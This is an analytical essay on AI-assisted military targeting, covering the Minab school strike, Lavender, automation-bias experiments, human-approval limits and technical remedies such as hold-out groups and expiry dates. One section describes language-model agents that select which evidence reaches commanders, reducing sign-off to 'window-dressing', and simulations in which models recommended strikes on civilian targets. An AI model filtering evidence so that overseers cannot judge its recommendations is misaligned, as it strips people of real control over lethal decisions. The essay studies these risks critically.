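These accounts partly conflict. Bloomberg's sources said that reviewers at every stage were highly confident that the site was military, while CNN's sources said that commanders had seen warnings about old intelligence. Both could be true if senior commanders dismissed the warnings and their subordinates never learned of the doubt. Reports also differ on what the Americans thought they were hitting. One person told The Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later reports describe an IRGC naval facility. Publishing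 the target file would probably resolve this.

### People, software and blame

Palantir rejects responsibility. According to Hindustan Times, the company told Bloomberg that others own the data in Maven and are responsible for finding weaknesses in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. This isn't evidence that Maven malfunctioned, but it suggests that software could have helped catch this kind of error, though no one had been using it for that purpose.

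Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the human analysts who build target lists long before a war. They said that AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, and that the compound in Minab was a fixed target that analysts had probably listed years earlier. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

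That last argument is plausible for a system instructed to search for schools, but it is not evidence about Maven as the military used it. According to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Military Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old and concern objects in images, so they are a poor guide to whether a newer system would have recognised a school, but they are a reason not to assume that it would.

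Other specialists blame ordinary carelessness about targets. Wes Bryant, a former senior targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated images was common, but that an image is only the start of an investigation. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the original Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had AI, and the outdated entry could have led to the same strike if CENTCOM had compiled its list on paper.

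Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI made the original error is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, even if it did not create the bad intelligence. Defense One similarly argues that Maven let planners produce targets faster than anyone could validate them.

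Attacking faster could hit more civilian sites before anyone corrects the target list, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one site in 200 on the list is now civilian. A force that attacks 10 sites a day will hit a civilian site every 20 days on average, so after the first mistake it has time to find the cause and check the rest of the list. A force that attacks 1,000 sites on the first day will hit about five civilian sites before anyone can learn from the first. The military realised within days that old information had led to the strike on the school, but by then it had attacked thousands of targets.

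The counterfactual test is inconclusive for Minab. A former senior official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Maven helped select the school if its ranking moved the IRGC compound into the first day's strikes, but not if planners would have attacked the whole compound that day anyway. The public does not know how Maven ranked the site or whether anyone changed that ranking.

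Even a small change in ranking could have mattered a great deal. The school was closing because the war had begun, and children were waiting to go home when the missiles arrived. If American forces had attacked a day later, the same mistaken entry would probably have led them to destroy an almost empty building. The old record explains why the school looked like a military target, but it doesn't explain the timing of the attack.

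So Minab is weak evidence that forecasts determine targets. The error began with an outdated record of the building's use, and no published report describes a model that predicted harm from the building. The case supports the narrower claim that a mistake in a recommendation can go uncorrected through several human reviews. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all helped approve the target, and most of them seem to have started from the same wrong record.

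A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The mission did not have to determine what Maven did to reach this finding. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

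### Looking for a feedback loop

A feedback loop in Gaza would require the results of strikes to change later scores. No public source shows that Israel retrained Lavender on the results of its strikes. If the army recorded everyone it killed as a confirmed militant, and developers retrained Lavender on those records, Lavender would give higher scores to people who had often phoned a man killed by mistake, and some of them might become targets. This could happen unnoticed, for the same reason that nobody could check the forecast about the bombed building.

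The officers did describe another kind of cycle, in which the air force attacked the people at the top of the list, commanders demanded more targets, and officers lowered the cut-off. Each round of strikes therefore led to targets with weaker evidence against them. This isn't a feedback loop as defined earlier, because the scores could have stayed the same throughout.

Maven has more of the capabilities a feedback loop needs. According to Klare, it can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. This meets the definition of a feedback loop, since strikes change the data behind later recommendations. But the loop could be harmless or even useful. If a strike destroys a radar station, Maven can remove it from the list, and if the strike misses, Maven can recommend another strike. The loop would be worrying if mistaken strikes made similar mistakes more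 likely, for instance because staff recorded a civilian building as a destroyed military one. No published evidence shows this happening in Iran.

The old record in Minab described what the building had been before the wall went up. No earlier strike had produced the record, so it did not come from a feedback loop either. Repeated reviews may have made it look better supported than it was, but they added no new evidence that the site was military.

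CENTCOM appears to have been slow to learn from the strike. A damage assessment normally has three stages. Cohen reports that the military finished the first two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the available intelligence. CENTCOM had also restricted access to interviews with the people involved. Cohen's sources said these interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed the criticism, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

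An outside reviewer could test for a feedback loop in either war by comparing target lists from before and after each wave of strikes. The reviewer would need to know why each target was added and whether any of those reasons depended on an earlier strike that nobody had checked.

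## What human approval does and does not control

American officials often answer worries about recommended targets by saying, as Admiral Cooper did during the Iran war, that humans make the final decision. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the Maven team had built tools that "amplify human judgment" (Stanley, 2026). Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he was confident there was a human in the loop.

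Software could choose most of the targets even if a human approves each one. Suppose a system searches 10,000 buildings and recommends 100, and an officer approves 90 of them. The software ruled out 9,900 buildings and the officer ruled out 10. If the software had recommended a different 100, the officer would have approved mostly different buildings, so under the counterfactual test the software selected the approved targets.

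Approval gives the officer a veto, which may still prevent terrible mistakes. How much it controls depends on whether the officer has:

- enough time to examine each recommendation
- information that does not come from the system
- an understanding of how the system fails
- the authority to refuse
- sight of the options that the system left out

Some of these conditions came up on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the loss of meaningful human control as a concern. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance discussed the time and information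 available to the person giving approval, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA discussed how AI shortens the time for decisions. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed how statistical systems fail and how to audit them.

### Eighty-six seconds

In Iran, many people reviewed targets, and they started before the war. The best-known figure on time does not account for this. Summers writes in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is the number of seconds in a day divided by 1,000, so it assumes that one person reviews every target, one after another, on the day of the attack.

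The staff time available for each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers and the days they have to prepare. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people, while the earlier cell had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. If 20 people worked around the clock on separate targets, they would have 29 minutes for each of 1,000 strikes with one day to prepare, and almost two and a half hours with five days. Nobody has published the number of reviewers in the Iran campaign, so none of these figures describes what happened there.

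Anyone who has to look at every target personally on the day, such as a senior commander, still has only 86 seconds for each, however many analysts are hired. The saving compared with 2003 comes from spending less staff time on each target. With 2,000 people, the same 1,000 strikes would leave 48 hours of staff time per target, a hundred times as much as with 20. Much of that work was probably moving data around, but some of it may have given people a chance to notice a mistake.

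A military can choose to spend some of the saved time checking targets. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 42 people could cover in one 12-hour shift. That is a small number of people for a military that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day, though CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had only one person.

Giving officers more time to review each name would not help much if commanders had set a low standard of evidence, because the officers would still approve most of the names. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers approving names from Lavender within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

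### Information from outside the system

An officer who spends an hour reading a file that the software compiled may only become more confident in the software's mistake. Suppose the software and the officer each miss 10% of the civilian buildings on a list. If the officer checks separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those buildings get past both, but if they rely on the same record and make the same mistakes, 10% do.

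Three members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help when a model misreads an image or invents a connection between two people. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated target database was itself a source people had compiled by hand. A second source is useful only if it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the first.

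### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out when people follow a machine's advice. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

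In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

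Switching sometimes helped, because the advice was often right. When people who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI switched between a right and a wrong answer, they ended up with the right one only about half the time. Among people who had also done badly in practice but knew more about AI, the figure was nearly 70%.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

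| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. This is fairly good evidence that automation bias varies between groups, and that people with military training need not be especially prone to it. It is weaker evidence that the training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, were better at the task, and took the survey three years after the public did. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who made these errors once the researchers accounted for the other differences.

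Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this is doubtful. They analysed 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. The counts therefore seem to include rounds where the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

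People sometimes cause great harm by rejecting good advice. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

Bad advice was probably easier to resist in the experiment than it is in a real targeting cell. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, so they had their own judgement to compare it with. An officer reviewing a recommended target usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook a danger because a machine raised no alarm, which is closer to what seems to have happened when staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

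### Knowing how the system fails

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, but the cadets had no way to know this. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response a sign of sound judgement, and in ordinary life it would be. An officer who hears that a system is thoroughly tested also has no way to know whether that makes its advice more likely to be right. If the supplier or the army exaggerates the testing, careful officers will trust the system too much.

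An overall accuracy figure does little to help an officer judge a particular target. An officer who knows only that a system is 90% accurate might approve everything, or refuse a tenth of the list at random. It would be more useful to know that the system often mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, since the officer could then look closely at every target labeled as a fuel truck.

A more accurate system can also make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets, and alert reviewers catch 70 of those mistakes, leaving 30. A better system is wrong about only 10, and its more trusting reviewers catch one, leaving 9. The better system is still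 safer, but its reviewers contribute very little to that safety.

### Authority to refuse

Officials do override software outside the laboratory, as Allegheny County's call workers did in about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. But they needed a supervisor's permission to override the label and none to follow it. When refusing takes more effort than agreeing, a tired or busy reviewer has a reason to agree even if they have no bias towards machines.

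Orders and routines can have the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, contributed to three deaths after its automated tracking and identification failed. The operators' organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior officers, not the operator's psychology. Better training for operators would not correct it.

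An officer may also need to refuse a recommendation that is accurate and lawful. Summers explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In one of Summers's examples, forces have located an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would probably end the talks. A reviewer who only had to confirm that the man is a commander would approve the strike.

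### Options that never reach the approver

The order in which software lists options can determine the result, even if a person judges each option well. If a system lists 500 valid targets and a commander has time to consider 50, the commander will probably consider the first 50. Summers calls this a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes tools that collect and display battlefield data from tools that suggest what to do, and argues that the second kind changes the decision itself. Wood and colleagues note two biases that are relevant here: people choose differently depending on how options are presented, and they tend to prefer action to inaction. A list of ten buildings to bomb encourages both biases unless it includes the option of waiting.

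The choice of model can change which options an officer sees. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. These models are now old and the simulations had no human commander, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that two models given the same scenarios can recommend very different targets. An officer who sees only one model's suggestions would not know what the other would have proposed.

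The timing of human review matters because a person who reviews a finished list can remove targets from it but has little chance of noticing a better option that is missing. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether humans review AI output and "at what point", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

### Agents that decide what to look for

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on language models make this problem much worse. Such an agent plans a series of steps, uses tools to carry them out, checks the results and continues until the task is done. Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that combine reports from many sensors and sources into a single picture of the battlefield.

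Older software combines data by rules its developers fixed in advance and asks for a person's input at set points. A commander could tell an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent would decide which cameras to redirect, which of two conflicting reports to believe, and whether it had enough evidence or should ask someone. Developers could write a rule about when to ask, but the agent's language model would usually have to interpret it. The agent's memory of earlier missions could also lead it to treat two situations differently when they look identical to the operator.

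Davidovic calls this a transfer of initiative and interpretation from people to machines. Her minimum standard for human control is that someone's judgement must be part of the explanation for why a target was hit. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who receives a police file. The file says that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor makes the formal decision to charge an innocent man, but the main reason for the mistake is what the police left out.

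She considers three replies to her argument. People exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but she thinks their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has set its own sub-goals. People could monitor the agent as it works, but there would be too much to follow without another AI. And a person may make the final decision, but only on evidence that the agent selected, like the prosecutor. She concludes that final sign-off in such cases is little more than "window-dressing".

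The argument is persuasive about officers who see only what the agent gives them, but less so as a claim that control is impossible. Commanders have always relied on analysts who leave things out, and they cope by questioning the analysts and consulting other sources. A prosecutor who could search the police archive might have found the video. Reviewers would have a similar chance if the agent kept a full record of what it searched and discarded, though they would need time to go through it. Commanders also still decide who is eligible for attack, and that decision can explain more of the deaths than any choice about sensors.

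Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have gone with these agents. There is no public evidence, for instance, that Anduril's battle-management software, Lattice, is built around one. But she quotes a January 2026 strategy in which the Pentagon promises to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She thinks a ban is unrealistic and recommends better testing, limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome, and some controls that do not depend on how the language model interprets them.

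### When oversight rules protect faulty tools

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human approval can do harm if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight and found that they were based on the assumption that people can provide it effectively. Research he reviewed suggests that people often cannot, because they follow bad advice and override good advice.

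Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight legitimise faulty tools. An agency can answer criticism of a tool's errors by promising that an official will check each case. If the official misses an error, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

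The 41 policies show how common the assumption is, but not how often oversight has failed under them. Allegheny's call workers are a partial counterexample, since they caught many wrong scores. Green's proposal is still reasonable if oversight works in some places and fails in others, because an agency would then have to find out whether its own oversight works. Armies would struggle to meet the requirement for public review because they keep most targeting details secret.

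Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software for recommending targets has escaped scrutiny because policymakers presume it leaves humans in charge. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover such software, possibly for this reason.

### Using AI to challenge recommendations

Summers accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up with AI-assisted targeting, but thinks AI could make them better as well as faster. Summers proposes a second system that would act as a "live red team", continually looking for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject each recommendation. It could also bring up relevant precedents or warn that a strike would upset an ally. Summers argues that commanders would have reason to want this because they risk their careers and possibly their freedom if they get a strike wrong.

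The second system would mainly help by directing reviewers' attention. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommended targets are mistakes, and the system flags 8 of them along with 99 valid targets. At half an hour each, reviewers could examine those 107 targets closely in about 54 hours, instead of 500 hours for the whole list. They would still miss two mistakes if they approved everything else without looking.

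This works only if the second system uses different information from the first. If both had relied on the outdated database, neither would have had data to flag the school in Minab. Summers also acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. An army could test whether the second system is worth that time by running exercises with and without it.

### Telling real approval from nominal approval

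Officers can sign off on every strike without judging any of them, so their refusal rate is better evidence of whether they are exercising judgement, at least when it is close to zero. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, an officer who approves 50 randomly chosen names in a row has almost certainly approved a mistake, because the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

A higher refusal rate does not prove that the review works. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 mistakes, and two officers each refuse 100 targets, or 10% of the list. One refuses at random and removes about 10 of the mistakes, so about 10% of the approved targets are still wrong. The other removes 80 of the mistakes, so about 2% of the approved targets are wrong.

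An army can tell these officers apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. It rarely knows this in war, but it can plant mistakes during training, much as airports test security staff by showing them false images of weapons on their X-ray screens. The planted mistakes should resemble the system's real ones, and some should involve leaving out a valid target. Officers should not know which exercises contain planted mistakes.

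The army should also be able to reconstruct why someone approved a target. Summers points to the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which established what the analysts had seen and assumed. Before a strike, officers could make such reviews easier by recording which evidence persuaded them and what they had checked outside the system. If the only recorded reason is a high score, the approval added nothing to the recommendation.

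The most direct test of human control over the whole process would be an exercise in which an army gives two similar teams the same intelligence but different recommended lists, then compares the targets they approve. If the teams had real control, they would remove many of the weaker recommendations, add good targets missing from their lists, and end up with similar final lists. If their final lists differed as much as the recommended ones, the software would have selected the targets, even though people approved them.

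## Technical measures that can interrupt the loop

When staff act on a score, they change the data that would show whether the score was right. The most direct remedy is to decide some cases without the score, so the agency can compare them with the rest. Other measures make mistakes easier to trace or keep old information off a target list.

### Leaving some people unscored

In the earlier example, retraining cut a patient's score from 40% to 20% because the first score had already prompted help. A hospital can correct for forecasts changing their own outcomes by leaving a random group of patients, called a hold-out group, unscored. Similar patients in that group still have a 40% risk, so a model fitted only to that group will give the right figure.

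Liley and colleagues suggest it as one of three remedies. Another is to model the effect of every intervention, but this requires more detailed records than most hospitals keep, and developers may mistake a change in the population for an effect of the treatment. The third is to fix in advance what staff do at each score, which takes decisions away from doctors and may bring the score under medical device rules.

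Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a hold-out group. Their doctors probably had reasons for not treating them, so they may differ from treated patients with the same score.

A larger hold-out group produces a better model but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost for N people, n of them held out, as

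k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model fitted to n people. If each extra person improves the model less than the one before, n has a single best value.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best hold-out group size for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. In a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. The region could then expect 8,172 cases, compared with roughly 9,000 if doctors never used the score. These figures imply about 15 to 35 extra cases among the women held out. A second method gave a group of 13,313 and almost the same total, so the exact size matters little. The researchers advise erring towards a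 group that is too large, because a model fitted to very few people can be worse than none. They used synthetic data because they had no access to the patients' records, so the numbers are only an illustration.

Small agencies would find this much harder. Under a common assumption about how models improve with data, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A town with 4,000 pregnancies would need to hold out roughly 1,000 women, or a quarter of the total.

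Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that in large populations, using a hold-out group leads to less total harm than either keeping the old model or retraining on everyone. The proof assumes that risks change over time and that a more accurate score prevents more harm. The second assumption is reasonable for aspirin but doubtful for Chicago's list, which had no specified service attached. The method can also fail if doctors learn the score's patterns and apply them to unscored patients. A hospital could prevent this by having different doctors treat the two groups.

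### Opening some inquiries at random

Unlike a hospital, a benefits agency learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if it investigates, so it needs to investigate some people whose scores would not have prompted an investigation.

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants and can open 10,000 inquiries a year. It opens 9,500 on the claimants with the highest scores and 500 on claimants chosen at random from the rest.

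| Claimants | Number | Inquiries | Fraud found | No fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 9,500 | 9,500 | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| Everyone else | 90,500 | 500 | 6 | 494 |

The random inquiries found fraud in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 20% among high scorers, so the score did much better than chance. Without the random inquiries, the agency would know that 80% of the people it investigated had done nothing wrong, but not whether the score did better than chance.

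They also let the agency estimate how many cases the score missed. If 1.2% of the 90,500 other claimants are committing fraud, the score missed about 1,090 cases and caught about 64% of the total. The agency can also estimate that 97,000 claimants are honest and that the score led to inquiries into about 8% of them.

With only six cases, the 95% range for the number missed runs from about 400 to 2,400. Five years of random inquiries would narrow it to roughly 700 to 1,550, if neither the score nor the amount of fraud changed. The agency would still learn little about small groups. If 5% of claimants were self-employed, only about 25 of them would face a random inquiry each year, and those inquiries would most likely find no fraud.

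Suppose that the next 500 people on the ranked list would have included 50 who were committing fraud. By investigating 500 people chosen at random instead, the agency finds 44 fewer cases, about 2% of its yearly total, and investigates 44 more honest people. It also has to explain to 494 people why they received an inquiry when nothing about their claims looked suspicious.

The random cases are useful for retraining because they come from people whom the old score ignored. Each case should get a weight of 181, since 500 inquiries represent 90,500 claimants. The correction to the urn model, which discounts crimes in heavily patrolled areas, relies on the same principle. But weighting cannot correct for careless inquiries. Investigators may not look as hard if they know that a case is random, so the agency should not tell them which cases are.

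### Adding noise to detect feedback

An agency may not know how its forecasts affect later ones, especially if several models use each other's output. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small random amount to each prediction and checking whether it affects later predictions. The random amount has nothing to do with the person or place, so any effect it has on later predictions must come from feedback.

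In their simplest example, raising today's prediction by δ raises tomorrow's by βδ. Someone who knows the noise added to each prediction can estimate β as

covariance(tomorrow's prediction, noise) / variance(noise).

Unlike the earlier calculation for the district with the clashes, this one does not require everything else to stay the same.

The estimate's standard error is about s/(σ√n), where s is the natural spread of tomorrow's predictions, σ is the spread of the noise and n is the number of predictions. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the scores and 1 point for the noise. The standard error is 10/(1 × 100), or 0.1, so feedback of 0.5 would be obvious, but feedback of 0.1 could easily be chance. To halve the error, the agency could double the noise or score four times as many people. It could also predict tomorrow's scores from today's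 and subtract those predictions before making the estimate. If this halves the spread, it also halves the error.

Wager and colleagues extend the method to feedback that isn't proportional to the prediction. They tested this on a search engine model with artificial feedback. They took about 100,000 records from its logs, used half to fit the model, and altered the other half according to about six rules that made some high predictions raise later ones. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. The test doesn't show that the method can find unknown feedback in a policing or military system.

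Adding random noise to scores to test the effect of police visits is harder when visits depend on a threshold. If police visit everyone who scores at least 80, a point of noise can change whether they visit someone at 79.5 but not someone at 95. The test would therefore not measure how visits affect the people with the highest scores. It also works less well when one case affects another, as when a patrol on one street changes what officers record on the next.

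Near a threshold, the noise also determines which targets are selected. This is usually harmless for search results and probably acceptable for offers of help, but it is a bad way to decide whom to arrest.

### Testing the whole policy

Hold-out groups and noise help keep a score accurate, but an accurate score can still lead to bad decisions. An agency can test the decisions by showing officials the score in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results with those from the remaining cases.

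Liu and colleagues describe a trial in an American court where judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Judges generally decided better, with or without the recommendations, than if the recommendations had been followed automatically. The system also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. A study of how well the system's score predicted misconduct might not have revealed these problems.

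*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial that a mental-health centre planned in order to test both the forecast and the response to it. The centre randomly divided people into two groups and offered extra outreach to people at several levels of predicted risk, but only in the first group. The second group shows how accurate the forecasts are when nobody gets extra help. Comparing the groups at each level of risk shows who benefits most from the outreach.

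Measuring a model's accuracy on people who received an intervention together with people who did not can be misleading. If outreach prevents nearly all the arrests of one type of person, a bad model that gives these people low scores will look accurate among those who received outreach. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, prove that this bias can lead an organisation to choose the worse of two models. They propose reweighting the treated group so that it resembles the untreated group. In their tests, this method chose the better model more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

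Trial results can also change what a score measures. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring people by the value of what would happen with and without an intervention. Such a score could rank a patient who would gain a lot from treatment above one who is at higher risk but would gain little. When Imai and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of a pretrial risk score, they reached substantially different conclusions about which policies were best. Someone still has to decide how much each outcome is worth, but that choice is visible.

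If officials share information, an agency may not be able to keep the score out of individual cases. It could instead introduce the score in a few offices at a time, in random order, and compare those offices with the ones still waiting. This staged roll-out needs many offices, and it works less well if people move between them or if staff in the waiting offices copy the new approach.

### Records that let someone rerun a decision

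An agency cannot evaluate a policy properly if it does not record what people did. Wisconsin gave schools dropout scores for pupils in grades 6 to 9, but Liu and colleagues report that nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded. If the scores had little effect, evaluators could not tell whether schools had ignored them or used them to choose programmes that did not work.

The American military has had a similar problem with strikes. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. US Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

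A useful record would contain the data the system held at the time, the model version, the cut-off, each candidate's score and rank, and what the officer saw and checked. A reviewer could then change one item and run the system again. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites people involved in the Minab investigation who said that staff entered the site into Maven and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. With a full record, a reviewer could correct the entry and see whether the school dropped off the list. The reviewer could also ask planners who had not seen Maven's ranking to choose that day's targets without it.

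These records can show whether the approving officer considered anything besides the recommendation. They come too late to affect that decision, but they can help with the next one if someone reviews them first. Some systems' recommendations are also hard to reproduce. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a reviewer might have to run it many times to see how often it recommends the same target.

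### Expiry dates

An expiry date on target data would prevent some targeting mistakes. Once the data on a site expired, the software would keep the site off target lists until someone had confirmed its current use. The Decoder reports that the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old and that some American data on targets in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

Commanders reportedly bypassed the target database's warnings, so an expiry rule would need to block an expired target until someone checked it. The check should also require new evidence. Otherwise, each review that left the Minab entry uncorrected would have reset its expiry date.

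The limit has to be long enough for the available analysts to meet it. If a database holds 5,000 fixed sites and analysts can check 20 a day, a full check takes 250 working days, so they could barely meet a one-year limit and could not meet a one-month limit. The military could set shorter limits for sites near homes and schools, where a mistake would do the most harm. No limit would catch every change, since a building can become a school the week after someone checks it.

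Deleting old data can also speed up a feedback loop, as it did in the urn model. An expiry date makes sense for a claim about the present, such as what a building is used for, but a count of past crimes may be more reliable if it covers a long period.

### Searching for reasons to reject a target

A disqualification check searches for signs that a site is in civilian use, such as a school's website or a new playground, whereas software that looks for targets collects evidence that the site is military. The check helps with both ranking and approval, because it can stop a bad candidate and give the officer a reason to refuse it.

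Albergotti writes that a Reuters search of Iranian business listings found the school in Minab. Palantir added a tool to Maven after the strike that makes this kind of check, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tool had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, brought in more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets.

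This is a sensible response, but the only public evidence that it works is a remark by one unnamed person. Nobody has published how many civilian sites the tool finds or misses. The military could measure this by giving the tool 200 known schools and clinics wrongly labelled as military sites. If it flagged 180 of them, it would have missed 10%. The test should include places with little public information, because a school with a website is much easier to find than one without.

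If the tool finds no sign that a site is civilian, that does not prove the site is military. Most family homes have no website, and no public listing will show that a man is not a militant. An enemy could also add a false school to a public map to protect a weapons store, so someone has to check what the tool finds.

Maven also cannot correct the military's main target database. If an analyst rejects a target in Maven but nobody updates the database, the same mistake can return on the next list.

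### Publishing how a system changes

Developers often publish a description of a model when they release it, but a feedback loop may appear only after months of use. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a document, called a reward report, that developers keep updating. In it, developers would explain what the system is meant to achieve, which kinds of feedback they considered, and why they chose particular measures of success. They would also specify what should prompt a revision.

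They designed the proposal for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by taking actions and receiving rewards. But they argue that people do something similar by hand when they repeatedly adjust an ordinary model in response to results. The proposal could therefore cover a police forecast that developers retrain every month.

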